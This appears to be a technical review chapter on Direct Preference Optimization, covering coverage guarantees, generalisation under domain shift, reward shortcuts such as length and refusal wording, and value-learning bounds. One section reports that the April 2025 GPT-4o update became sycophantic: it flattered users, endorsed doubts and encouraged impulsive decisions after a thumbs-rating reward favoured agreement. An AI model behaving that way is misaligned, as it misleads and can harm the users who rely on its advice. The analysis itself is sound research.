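Huang and colleagues prove that their policy does nearly as well as any other policy whose answers the data cover well. The number of comparisons this takes depends on how well the data cover that other policy. For DPO, the number depends on the worst-covered policy that training could reach, even if the best policy is well covered. They also prove that adding a supervised term to DPO, a popular fix, does not give the same guarantee for models as complicated as neural networks. Their guarantee assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the compared answers came from the reference policy. It also requires a good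 choice of beta, and they do not know how to find the best value from the data alone.

The assumption about where the answers came from often fails. Developers commonly train small models on answers written by larger, proprietary models, and cannot look up the probabilities those models assigned to the answers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption with an ensemble called PEPO. PEPO divides the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a lightweight version of the model on each with a modified DPO loss. To answer a prompt, it gives each possible answer roughly the lowest probability that any member of the ensemble assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one.

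Suppose one member gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 5% and 35%, while another gives them 60%, 35% and 5%. Taking the lower value for each answer gives 60%, 5% and 5%, and rescaling these to sum to 100% raises A to 86%. An answer to which only one member gives a high probability, perhaps because of a chance pattern in its subset, gets little weight. Rescaling over all possible answers is computationally infeasible, so PEPO draws an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how closely the others agree. If they disagree strongly, PEPO may have to draw many answers before it accepts one. A faster version approximates the procedure token by token.

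Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee like the one for chi-squared preference optimization, though only for a finite table of prompts and answers. They report that PEPO consistently beat DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also did well on one with 34 billion. They warn against relying on early stopping instead, because the loss on held-out pairs is only loosely related to the quality of the model's answers. But PEPO can only detect disagreement between its members. All the subsets come from the same labellers, so the members will tend to agree on any taste those labellers share, whether or not the model's users share it.

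### The quality of the chosen answers

Developers can also improve the answers before training. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to sort answers to each prompt into five levels of quality, then built DPO datasets from different combinations and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the model trained to prefer the best answers over the worst scored 36.5 on AlpacaEval 2. When they replaced the worst answers with better rejected ones, the scores were between 33.6 and 34.5. When they kept the worst answers as the rejected ones but lowered the quality of the chosen answers, the score fell to 25.8.

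When the chosen answers are better, the gap in quality within each pair is usually wider too, so the researchers separated the two effects. Raising the quality of the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers the same added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. This helps explain how Olmo 3 could use pairs whose answers nobody had compared.

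In another experiment, the chosen answers stayed fixed while the current model wrote the rejected ones throughout training. Pan and colleagues show that the gradient of the DPO loss is then close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 were also close, at 37.6 for DPO and 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning. Under these conditions, comparing good answers with bad ones adds little to the benefit of imitating the good ones.

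The finding fits the theory of response coverage, since a model can learn more from comparisons that include excellent answers. But rejected answers can still matter, as *Unintentional Unalignment* found that training on pairs of similar refusals can make a model more likely to comply, and a chat benchmark might not reveal this change. A single reward model ranked the answers by quality, so the "best" answers may have been best only by the standards of the people whose preferences it had learned.

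## Experiments on prompts unlike the training prompts

Poor response coverage can harm a model's answers even to prompts it was trained on. Prompt shift is another problem, which researchers usually measure by training a model on one kind of prompt and testing it on another. In three studies, researchers trained models on people's preferences between summaries of informal Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They reached different conclusions about DPO, partly because they measured different things.

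"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" (2023) tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on news articles after training it on Reddit preferences with either DPO or PPO. GPT-4 compared each version's summaries with human ones. On Reddit posts, the win rate was about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. On news articles, it fell to 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. DPO also led on news articles, by 31% to 23%, when the models chose their words slightly more randomly.

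"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" calls this initial evidence that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO. PPO was also trained on unlabelled Reddit posts, a possible advantage, yet its win rate fell more on news. But the result comes from one model and one change of task, and both DPO and PPO lost most of their comparisons with the human news summaries.

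### Ranking unfamiliar answers

A model trained with DPO can also rank answers that other models wrote, because its implicit reward gives any answer a score. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this implicit reward with an explicit reward model, the separate scorer that RLHF uses. Both learned from the same pairs. In the main experiments, they trained three language models, each with 2 or 7 billion parameters, on three datasets and tested each combination on five other datasets.

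On new pairs from the training source, the two kinds of reward were equally accurate, at about 77% on average. On the other datasets, the explicit reward ranked 66.3% of pairs correctly and the implicit reward 63.5%. Lin and colleagues report this difference as an average drop of 3%, with a maximum of 7%. The change of dataset had a much larger effect: it lowered accuracy by about 10 points for the explicit reward and 13 for the implicit one.

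Even those figures overstate the effect of shift, because some preferences are harder to predict than others. When the 2-billion-parameter model was trained on UltraFeedback, its explicit reward ranked 78% of new UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58% of pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about conversations with an assistant. Training on HH-RLHF itself raised accuracy on those pairs only to 70%. So roughly 7 points of the 20-point gap reflect how hard HH-RLHF is to predict, and 12 reflect the mismatch between the datasets.

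These datasets differ in their answers and judges as well as their prompts. To change only the prompts, Lin and colleagues trained the smallest model on the Reddit summaries and tested it on pairs of news summaries that the same labellers had judged. The implicit reward again did worse than the explicit one.

The difference also affects iterative DPO. After ordinary DPO, the smallest model had a win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Two further rounds raised this to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

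Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the weakness to implicit reward models' dependence on specific wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the particular tokens in the answer, so raising the score of one phrasing can leave another phrasing's score unchanged or lower it.

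They demonstrated this with four sentences that agree with a statement and four that disagree. Both the explicit and implicit reward models learned to prefer agreement and ranked these sentences perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the sentences, the explicit model still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time.

They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, and the results were less one-sided.

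| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback pairs with paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward on familiar subjects, where Lin and colleagues had found no difference, but better on maths and code. Lin and colleagues' results on reasoning were mixed. The explicit reward of their smallest model led by 83% to 72% after training on UltraFeedback, but the implicit reward led by 74% to 62% after training on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. An explicit reward is clearly safer when the wording of the answers changes, but neither kind is reliably better on a new subject.

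Neither kind of reward generalised from very narrow training data. After training on maths answers alone, both were 97% accurate on new maths pairs but only 50% to 52% accurate on chat and code, about the same as guessing.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which changing the answers also reduced a reward model's accuracy more than changing the prompts did. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 70.3%, while replacing some words of the answers with random ones lowered it to 65.7%. Tests like these depend on existing labelled datasets. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the cases where two reward models disagree most, and ask a judge to decide only those. They also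 report systematic failures to generalise.

A model that ranks answers accurately may still write bad ones. Razin and colleagues trained a small model to distinguish valid routes through a network from invalid ones, where a valid route visits every point once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, yet the model could not write a single valid route. Measuring how well a model answers unfamiliar prompts therefore requires testing the answers it writes.

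### Five training methods on the same shift

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested five preference-training methods on prompts unlike the training prompts. The experiments started from the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, so no earlier preference training could affect the results. The standard recipe, which the paper calls source-only, uses only data from the source domain for both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

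Besides DPO and PPO, the experiments included Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable rather than from pairs. Odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO) trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, adds a term that favours it over the rejected one, and uses no reference policy.

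For summaries and general questions, GPT-5 nano served as the judge, comparing each model's answer with a human one. The researchers checked its judgments on questions from an engineering forum and a cooking forum. It agreed with individual human raters between 62% and 80% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. For evidence that language models can judge summaries, the researchers relied on earlier studies that used GPT-4. Differences of a point or two in the win rates below therefore mean little.

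These are Llama's win rates when all of its training data came from Reddit.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 81.06% | 51.10% | 29.96 |
| Fine-tuning, then ORPO | 60.96% | 35.30% | 25.66 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 |
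| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO over-specialises in the source domain and that GRPO prevents this. They suggest that DPO repeatedly reinforces whatever distinguishes a fixed set of comparisons, while GRPO learns from new answers that change as the model does. Zeng and colleagues similarly attribute DPO's weak generalisation to limited coverage in the preference data.

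But DPO and GRPO performed almost equally well on news, at 58.09% and 58.78%. DPO's gap is eight times as large because it did 27 points better than GRPO on Reddit. Llama already had a 29-point gap before this training, so DPO widened it by less than three points.

Compared with the fine-tuned models they started from, DPO gained 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, GRPO gained 3 and 23, and PPO lost 15 on Reddit but gained 24 on news. DPO learned something about Reddit summaries that didn't help on news, which could fairly be called specialisation, but there is no sign that it made the news summaries worse. Karouzos and colleagues attribute PPO's negative gap partly to forgetting and to unstable training, so the gap shouldn't be counted in PPO's favour.

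### What a gap measures

The larger the generalisation gap, the more a test on familiar prompts can mislead. A developer who tested Llama only on Reddit posts would have expected DPO to win about 90% of comparisons and to beat GRPO easily. On news, DPO won 58% and had no advantage over GRPO.

A model can have a smaller gap and still do worse on the new prompts. ORPO had a smaller gap than DPO but scored 23 points lower on news. The gap can also reflect a difference in test difficulty rather than an effect of training. The Reddit score measures how often the judge prefers a model's summary to a Reddit user's, while the news score measures how often it prefers the model's summary to published news highlights. If the highlights are harder to beat, a model that summarises Reddit posts and news articles equally well will still show a gap.

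OLMo-3-7B is a clear example of this problem. The pretrained model had almost no gap, scoring 41.8% on Reddit and 39.1% on news, and source-only DPO left a gap of only about one point. The gap grew to 21 points when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries and then applied DPO to the Reddit preferences, which brought its scores to 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news. This training improved the model by 46 points on Reddit and 28 on news, but the gap alone would suggest that it did serious harm.

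GRPO didn't keep the gaps small on OLMo either. Its source-only gap was 8 points, larger than DPO's, and its gap after the mixed fine-tuning was 17. The difference between the two methods on Llama may therefore depend on the model as much as on the method.

In *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), DPO fell behind GRPO on new prompts. The researchers trained an image model on 5,600 prompts for detailed scenes and also tested it on short prompts beginning "a photo of". With a reward model that had learned from human rankings of images, DPO scored 53.9 on detailed prompts to GRPO's 50.5, but 77.3 on short ones to GRPO's 79.2. The original model scored 78.0 on the short prompts, so DPO had made it slightly worse on them.

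With a different reward model, DPO scored 80.0 on the short prompts and GRPO scored 81.0, both better than the original. GRPO's average lead on these prompts was only about 1%, and DPO's results varied more with the choice of reward model. Tong and colleagues found that repeated rounds of DPO kept improving performance on the detailed prompts but eventually lowered it on the short ones. Adding more varied training prompts improved DPO's performance on both.

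### Cooking questions and harmful requests

In their second test, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on preferences from Reddit's AskEngineers forum and tested them on questions from AskCulinary. The two forums have different readers as well as different subjects, so the test mixes prompt shift with group shift. The gaps were small, rarely more than 8 points in either direction. Even before training, Llama had a higher win rate on cooking (61.4%) than on engineering (54.6%).

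The judge missed a shift towards engineering-style answers, though. When one person asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the pretrained model explained that they flavour the gravy. After DPO on the engineering preferences, the model wrote mostly about keeping the bird from sticking and burning, soaking up fat, and avoiding smoke and fires. The judge had instructions to choose the more helpful answer, and an answer in the style of an engineer can still be helpful.

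The researchers then told the judge to consider whether an answer sounded like a professional cook and to mark down technical jargon. The source-only DPO model's win rate on cooking fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. The fall confirms that the engineering style had carried over, but it doesn't show that home cooks would mind it, because the researchers had told the judge what to penalise. It also shows that a near-zero gap can mean the judge's assessment doesn't take account of what changed.

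In the third test, which measured safety, the researchers trained models on comparisons of answers to requests about cybercrime, then tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. The safety score is the percentage of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. Llama trained with GRPO scored 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence. The gap is only about 4 points, but the tool flagged most of the answers in both domains.

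One possible reason is that the labels record which of two answers was safer, and the safer one may still be harmful. KTO performed better than DPO on OLMo when the researchers skipped the fine-tuning stage, scoring 74.5% on cybercrime and 76.5% on violence, compared with 55.2% and 58.1% for DPO.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Developers often have many prompts from their target domain but no preference data. Karouzos and colleagues tested a remedy called pseudo-labelling. A larger "teacher" model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, writes three answers to each target-domain prompt. The method pairs each one with the existing answer from the dataset, labelling the teacher's answer as chosen and the existing one as rejected without comparing them.

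Llama's win rate on news rose substantially, to 83.4%, when it imitated the teacher's news summaries. Preference training on the artificial pairs did not raise it further. KTO came closest, at 83.0%, while DPO reduced it to 78.5%. The benefit thus came from imitating better answers, which fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen answers matters most in DPO.

The researchers' measure of success also favoured this remedy. Their judge chose the teacher's news summary over the original in 96.5% of 200 sampled pairs, so a model that learns to write like the teacher will almost certainly score well with this judge, whether or not readers prefer the result.

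On safety, most methods that used the teacher's answers scored above 95% on violent requests. The teacher had explicit instructions to decline harmful requests and suggest safe alternatives, so the models were copying a policy that was never clear in the source comparisons. But the gain was easily lost, as OLMo scored 95.6% after imitating the teacher and only 63.1% after a further stage of DPO on the artificial pairs.

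To find out whether the domain or the teacher's quality mattered more, the researchers also trained Llama on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts.

| Source of training data | Fine-tuning only, Reddit | Fine-tuning only, news | With DPO, Reddit | With DPO, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 59.6% | 36.1% | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Teacher's Reddit summaries | 72.4% | 44.2% | 90.5% | 62.9% |
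| Teacher's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% | 95.8% | 78.5% |

With DPO, using the teacher on Reddit posts added 5 points to the score on news, and switching the teacher to news articles added another 16. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the domain. The Reddit results fit this explanation less well, because training on news raised the fine-tuned model's score on Reddit to 95.7%, while training on Reddit raised it only to 72.4%. The judge may have favoured some other feature of the teacher's news summaries, perhaps their length, in both domains.

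The larger amount of data is unlikely to be the reason. Using only 10% of the artificial data changed the news score from 83.4% to 83.7% for imitation and from 78.5% to 77.1% for DPO. This suggests that developers can label far less than the full dataset, but a tenth of it is still tens of thousands of examples, so the result doesn't show that a handful would be enough.

They also don't need a teacher if they have some good answers from the new domain. Fine-tuning Llama on a mixture of the original Reddit and news summaries, without any preference training, gave a win rate of 57.3% on news, about the same as source-only DPO. Fine-tuning on news first, then on Reddit, and then applying DPO to the Reddit preferences gave 65.6% on news and 91.9% on Reddit.

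The order of fine-tuning mattered. Without the DPO stage, fine-tuning on news and then Reddit gave 56.4% on news, while the reverse order gave 35.2%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the late switch to news made the model forget some of what it had learned about summarising.

### The loss of variety

Training on the teacher's answers made summaries of the same article much more alike. To measure this, Karouzos and colleagues had each version of Llama write 16 summaries for each of 500 news articles. They computed semantic diversity as one minus the average similarity in meaning between summaries of the same article, so a score of zero would mean all 16 had essentially the same meaning.

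| Method | Source-only training | Training on the teacher's news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.35 | 0.25 |

DPO roughly halved the diversity of the source-only model's summaries, but imitating the teacher reduced diversity more, even without preference training. PPO and GRPO kept more variety under pseudo-labelling, possibly because they train on the model's own samples. This didn't hold for source-only training, where PPO gave the least varied summaries of all.

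This loss of variety would be more serious for fiction or advice, where several good answers can differ, than for summarization. Sixteen summaries of one article should agree about its main points, and fine-tuning on the original news summaries also reduced the score to 0.30.

The summaries also became more alike across articles. Those about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all began with "The article discusses" and continued in much the same way, whereas source-only training had produced a distinct tone for each. The researchers call this structural mode collapse, but the stock phrases appeared in only about 10% of the summaries. The teacher used them in 10.5% of its own summaries, compared with about 0.2% of the human ones. The smaller model had closely copied the teacher's use of these phrases, and the judge's win rates did not reflect it.

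### New languages and harder tasks

Changing the language of the prompts can do much less damage than changing the task. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used a reward model built on a multilingual language model, with preference data entirely in English. The reward model picked the better of two answers 88.2% of the time on average across 23 languages.

The researchers then had a 9-billion-parameter model write 64 answers to each prompt in seven European languages, and used the reward model's scores to choose pairs for DPO. After DPO, scores on standard tests in three other languages rose by 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish. Supervised fine-tuning on translated answers lowered scores by 5 to 8 points in each of the three. These small gains from DPO show that it need not harm a model outside its training languages.

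Zhang and colleagues point out that the model's pretraining data probably included all three languages. They also translated their prompts from English, so the tests provide little evidence about whether speakers of each language want different things from a model.

Other papers report similar results. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that preferences learned in English transferred to most of the other languages it tested, without any preference data in those languages. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) found that DPO transferred better than supervised fine-tuning when a reasoning task required a new answer format, and that combining the two worked best.

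Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trained a reward model on English questions and answers from Reddit and tested it on Korean, Thai and Chinese versions. Without training on preferences in those languages, the model averaged 62% accuracy, compared with 66% for a model trained on preferences in the test language.

The method closed this gap using text in the new language without preference labels. While the reward model learns from the English comparisons, a second component learns to distinguish the reward model's internal representations of English text from those of text in the new language. The language model learns to make these representations indistinguishable, which discourages the reward from depending on features peculiar to English. Average accuracy rose to 66%.

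The same method helped much less on a harder task. Wu and Choudhury trained a reward model to score short fragments of arguments and tested it on complete student essays. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human ratings. Using unlabelled essays raised this only to 0.56, about the same as simpler methods, while training on labelled essays gave a correlation of 0.86.

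## Why data from few scenarios can teach the wrong rule

Models do worse on unfamiliar prompts partly because of underdetermination. As the cooking comparisons illustrated, two rules can fit narrow data equally well but rank responses differently on other prompts. Which rule a model learns then depends on details of training unrelated to what people want.

### Accuracy and length

A reward model might score answers using only accuracy and length, multiplying each by a learned weight and adding the results. If the chosen answer in all 2,000 cooking pairs is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the rejected one, only the sum of the two weights affects the loss. The last column below shows the result of applying three possible sets of weights to a question about medicines, where the accurate answer is one unit shorter than a wrong one.

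| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Lead of the chosen answer, cooking | Lead of the accurate answer, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

All three have a loss of 0.05 on every cooking pair, so neither another million such pairs nor a test on held-out cooking pairs would distinguish them. Gradient descent starting with both weights at zero raises them equally and reaches the middle row, where the model is equally likely to prefer either answer to the medicine question. If length varied twice as much in the units the network uses, the weight on length would grow twice as fast, and the model would prefer the long wrong answer.

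In most real datasets the two features coincide often but not always. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out what DPO learns in that case, for a simple policy whose log probabilities are weighted sums of features and whose margins are still small. Measure each feature so that the average squared difference between two answers is 1. Let $m_a$ and $m_\ell$ be the chosen answer's average lead in accuracy and in length, and let $\rho$ be the average product of the two differences, which is 1 when they always coincide. With one feature of each kind, their solution for the weight on length reduces to

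$$w_\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{m_\ell - \rho\, m_a}{1-\rho^2}$$

The numerator is positive when chosen answers are longer than their accuracy alone would predict, for instance because raters slightly prefer longer answers. Narrow data can magnify this excess by making accuracy and length strongly correlated, which shrinks the denominator. At $\rho = 0.9$ the denominator is 0.19, so a small rater bias counts about five times as much as it would if accuracy and length were unrelated. At $\rho = 1$ the numerator and denominator are both zero, as in the cooking example.

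Moya and colleagues conclude that DPO generally gives some weight to irrelevant features, such as length, even with unlimited data. There are exceptions, because the two terms in the numerator can cancel. If the labels depended only on accuracy and followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, a perfect fit on unlimited data would give length no weight, provided length and accuracy sometimes diverged. Length gains weight when raters like it for its own sake, when the model represents accuracy poorly, or when training stops early, since the first steps increase the weight of any feature that chosen answers have more of. More data from the same source doesn't remove any of these causes.

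Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the irrelevant feature. Training pulls the score difference on a tie towards zero. In the cooking example, a few ties between long and short answers of equal accuracy would make the accuracy-only rule the best fit. In experiments with language models, Moya and colleagues found that ties reduced reliance on irrelevant features without lowering accuracy on familiar data. But the developer has to suspect the shortcut before writing ties that expose it.

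### Length, formatting and refusals

Length is the best-documented shortcut. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings on it, including evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards long answers in the preference data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks can also raise a reward model's score, whether or not the answer is helpful.

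A dataset can contain such shortcuts even if no rater prefers them. Part of the Olmo 3 preference data pairs a large model's answers with a very small model's, and two models usually differ in style as well as in quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines datasets in which one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. With some Qwen and Gemma models, length alone was enough to distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones. With one pair of Olmo 2 models, the lengths were similar, but DPO still gave poor results. The researchers counted formatting marks, such as bold text and hash signs, in these models' answers to school maths problems. A simple classifier could easily use those counts to identify which model wrote an answer. This shows that a formatting shortcut was available and is a plausible cause of the poor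 results, but not that DPO used it.

In safety data, a reward model can learn to recognise the wording of a refusal instead of the danger in a request. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an automated search of RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons for testing reward models, for surface features that predict labels. In the safety questions, the odds of being the chosen answer were 161 times higher for apologetic refusals than for other answers. Declining is often right on such questions, so an apology is a reasonable cue for them. But a reward model that has learned to prefer apologies will do as well on these pairs as one that has learned to decline dangerous requests, and only the first will favour an apology to someone who asks how to kill weeds.

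A cue that marks the better answer for one kind of prompt can also mark the worse answer for another. In the Focus section of RewardBench 2, longer or heavily formatted answers were mostly the rejected ones. A model trained on comparisons where longer answers usually won would be at a disadvantage there.

Removing length from the data altogether isn't a safe fix, because people sometimes want a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of reducing the link between reward and length also reduced overall accuracy, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also notes that length corrections often go too far. Its test uses school maths problems, whose answers can be shortened or padded without becoming wrong, and counts a preference for length as a fault only if verbosity outweighs correctness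 in the reward model's scores.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, learned a shortcut of this kind in an update that OpenAI released in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why an update to GPT-4o made it more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings contain information about quality, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting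 sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's checks mostly missed the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Those user trials relied partly on the same thumbs ratings, so they were unlikely to reveal that the ratings rewarded the wrong thing. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

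The case supports the argument about shortcuts better than the one about narrow data. ChatGPT's users ask about nearly everything, so the ratings probably covered a huge range of prompts. If people reward agreement whatever the topic, collecting more ratings would not have helped. Scenarios are still relevant because OpenAI said it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although many people had begun to ask for it, and a preference for agreement can do the most harm there. The company had also combined several changes at once, so we cannot tell from its account how much the ratings contributed.

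### How one comparison affects another prompt

Underdetermination explains why several rules fit the data. To predict what a model will do on a particular new prompt, one also needs to know how training on one prompt changes its behaviour on another. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, derive this for a simplified case, in which each answer is a single token and DPO trains only the model's last layer. The earlier layers convert a prompt $x$ into a list of numbers, $g(x)$, which stays fixed. Write $m$ for the margin on a new prompt and $m_i$ for the margin on training pair $i$. During training, $m$ changes at a rate proportional to

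$$\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-m_i)\; s_i\; \big(g(x_i)\cdot g(x)\big)$$

Each training pair contributes a product of three factors:

- $\sigma(-m_i)$ is the weight DPO gives the pair, which shrinks as the model learns it.
- $s_i$ measures how far the two prompts share preferred and rejected answers. It is 2 if both answers are the same, 0 if the prompts have no answer in common, and −2 if the preference is reversed.
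- $g(x_i)\cdot g(x)$ measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two prompts are.

Suppose the model has learned to prefer "Yes" to "No" on a question about roasting chicken. The margin between the two answers grows almost as much on a question about roasting duck, which has a similarity of 0.9 and the same right answer. On a question about a tenancy agreement, with a similarity of 0.05, the margin grows one eighteenth as much as on the duck question. If every training prompt is about cooking, the margin on the tenancy question barely changes, and the model answers it much as it did before training.

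The model's answer to the tenancy question can also shift by accident. Im and Li found that Llama 3.1 8B represents statements about quite different values in broadly similar ways, because all the representations share a large component. As a result, every training pair has a small effect on the model's response to every prompt. If "Yes" is the preferred answer in 80% of the training pairs and "No" in 20%, these effects add up to a push towards "Yes" on the tenancy question, whatever the right answer is. Im and Li's theory assumes equal numbers of statements for and against each value, so the pushes largely cancel, but a narrow dataset may not have that balance.

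The factor for shared answers is also zero when two phrasings share no tokens, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that implicit rewards depend on specific wording. For real answers, which have many tokens, Im and Li's equation has more terms, and they prove no guarantee. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the representations, so the equation describes only a tendency.

### How many examples each value needs

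From this equation, Im and Li derive a bound on errors when a model has to learn many values at once. They treat each value as two clusters of statements, one that expresses the value and one that opposes it. With $K$ values and $Q$ training examples in each cluster, the share of new examples that the model ranks wrongly is at most

$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q/45}$$

For ten values, the bound drops below 1 at about 730 examples per cluster and below 5% at about 880. For a hundred values, it drops below 5% at about 1,000 per cluster. The number of examples needed for each value grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of values, but the total grows more than elevenfold, from about 17,600 to 199,000, because every value needs its own examples.

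The theorem gives no real assurance at these sample sizes. Its bound holds only with a certain probability, which has a separate formula. For ten values, that formula gives a probability below zero, and so no guarantee, until each cluster has at least about 160,000 examples. The theorem also requires the statements in a cluster to lie close together, with an average squared distance from the centre of at most about 0.005. Im and Li measured 0.227 for real personas, on roughly the same scale. Their result is good evidence that more values require more data, but not for any particular number of examples.

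Researchers tested the trend on Anthropic's collection of statements that people with various traits, or "personas", would or would not make. A risk-averse person, for example, would agree with a statement about playing it safe. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas, using 90% of the statements for training and the rest for testing. Over the same number of training steps, margins grew more slowly with more personas, on both training and test statements. Two other models showed a similar pattern with up to eight personas.

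| Personas | Test error, Mistral 7B | Training margin, Mistral 7B | Test error, Qwen3 8B | Training margin, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.99 | 0% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.87 | 2.7% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.85 | 9.8% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 5.6% | 1.73 | 18.3% | 0.23 |

Each row of the experiment uses different personas, so the later rows may contain harder ones. The one-persona row used a belief in rule utilitarianism, while the eight-persona row included political conservatism and a wish to replace human oversight. Qwen's low margin on eight personas also suggests that it hadn't finished learning them, so longer training might have removed much of the error.

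Every test statement also came from a persona in the training data. The results therefore show that learning many values at once is slower, but they don't show what happens with a value missing from the training data, a limit Im and Li acknowledge. The prediction that training barely changes the model's response to an unfamiliar prompt comes from their equation, not from this experiment.

### Common comparisons outvote rare ones

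A model can still learn the wrong behaviour for a rare scenario that its dataset covers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO fits the implicit reward closest to people's true preferences, with the error on each comparison weighted by how often that comparison appears in the data. The weights make no difference if the model can match every preference exactly. If it can't, training favours fitting the frequent comparisons over the rare ones.

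Their example has one prompt and three answers, with true scores of 2 (best), 1 (decent) and 0 (poor). The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The model has only one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the best, decent and poor answers probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. It can't make the decent answer more likely relative to the poor one without making the best answer less likely. Here is what DPO learns from unlimited data with beta at 1, for different shares of comparisons between the decent and poor answers. The other two kinds of comparison split the remainder equally.

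| Share of decent-versus-poor comparisons | Probability of best answer | Probability of decent answer | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 48% | 20% | 1.17 |
| 65% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 16% | 54% | 0.87 |
| 100% | 9% | 67% | 0.85 |

The reference policy has an average score of 1. Beyond about 65%, training makes the model worse than it was at the start, even though every label came from people's true preferences and the reference policy covers all three answers. RLHF with accurate scores would move $\theta$ in the opposite direction and write the best answer about 67% of the time, for an average score of 1.42.

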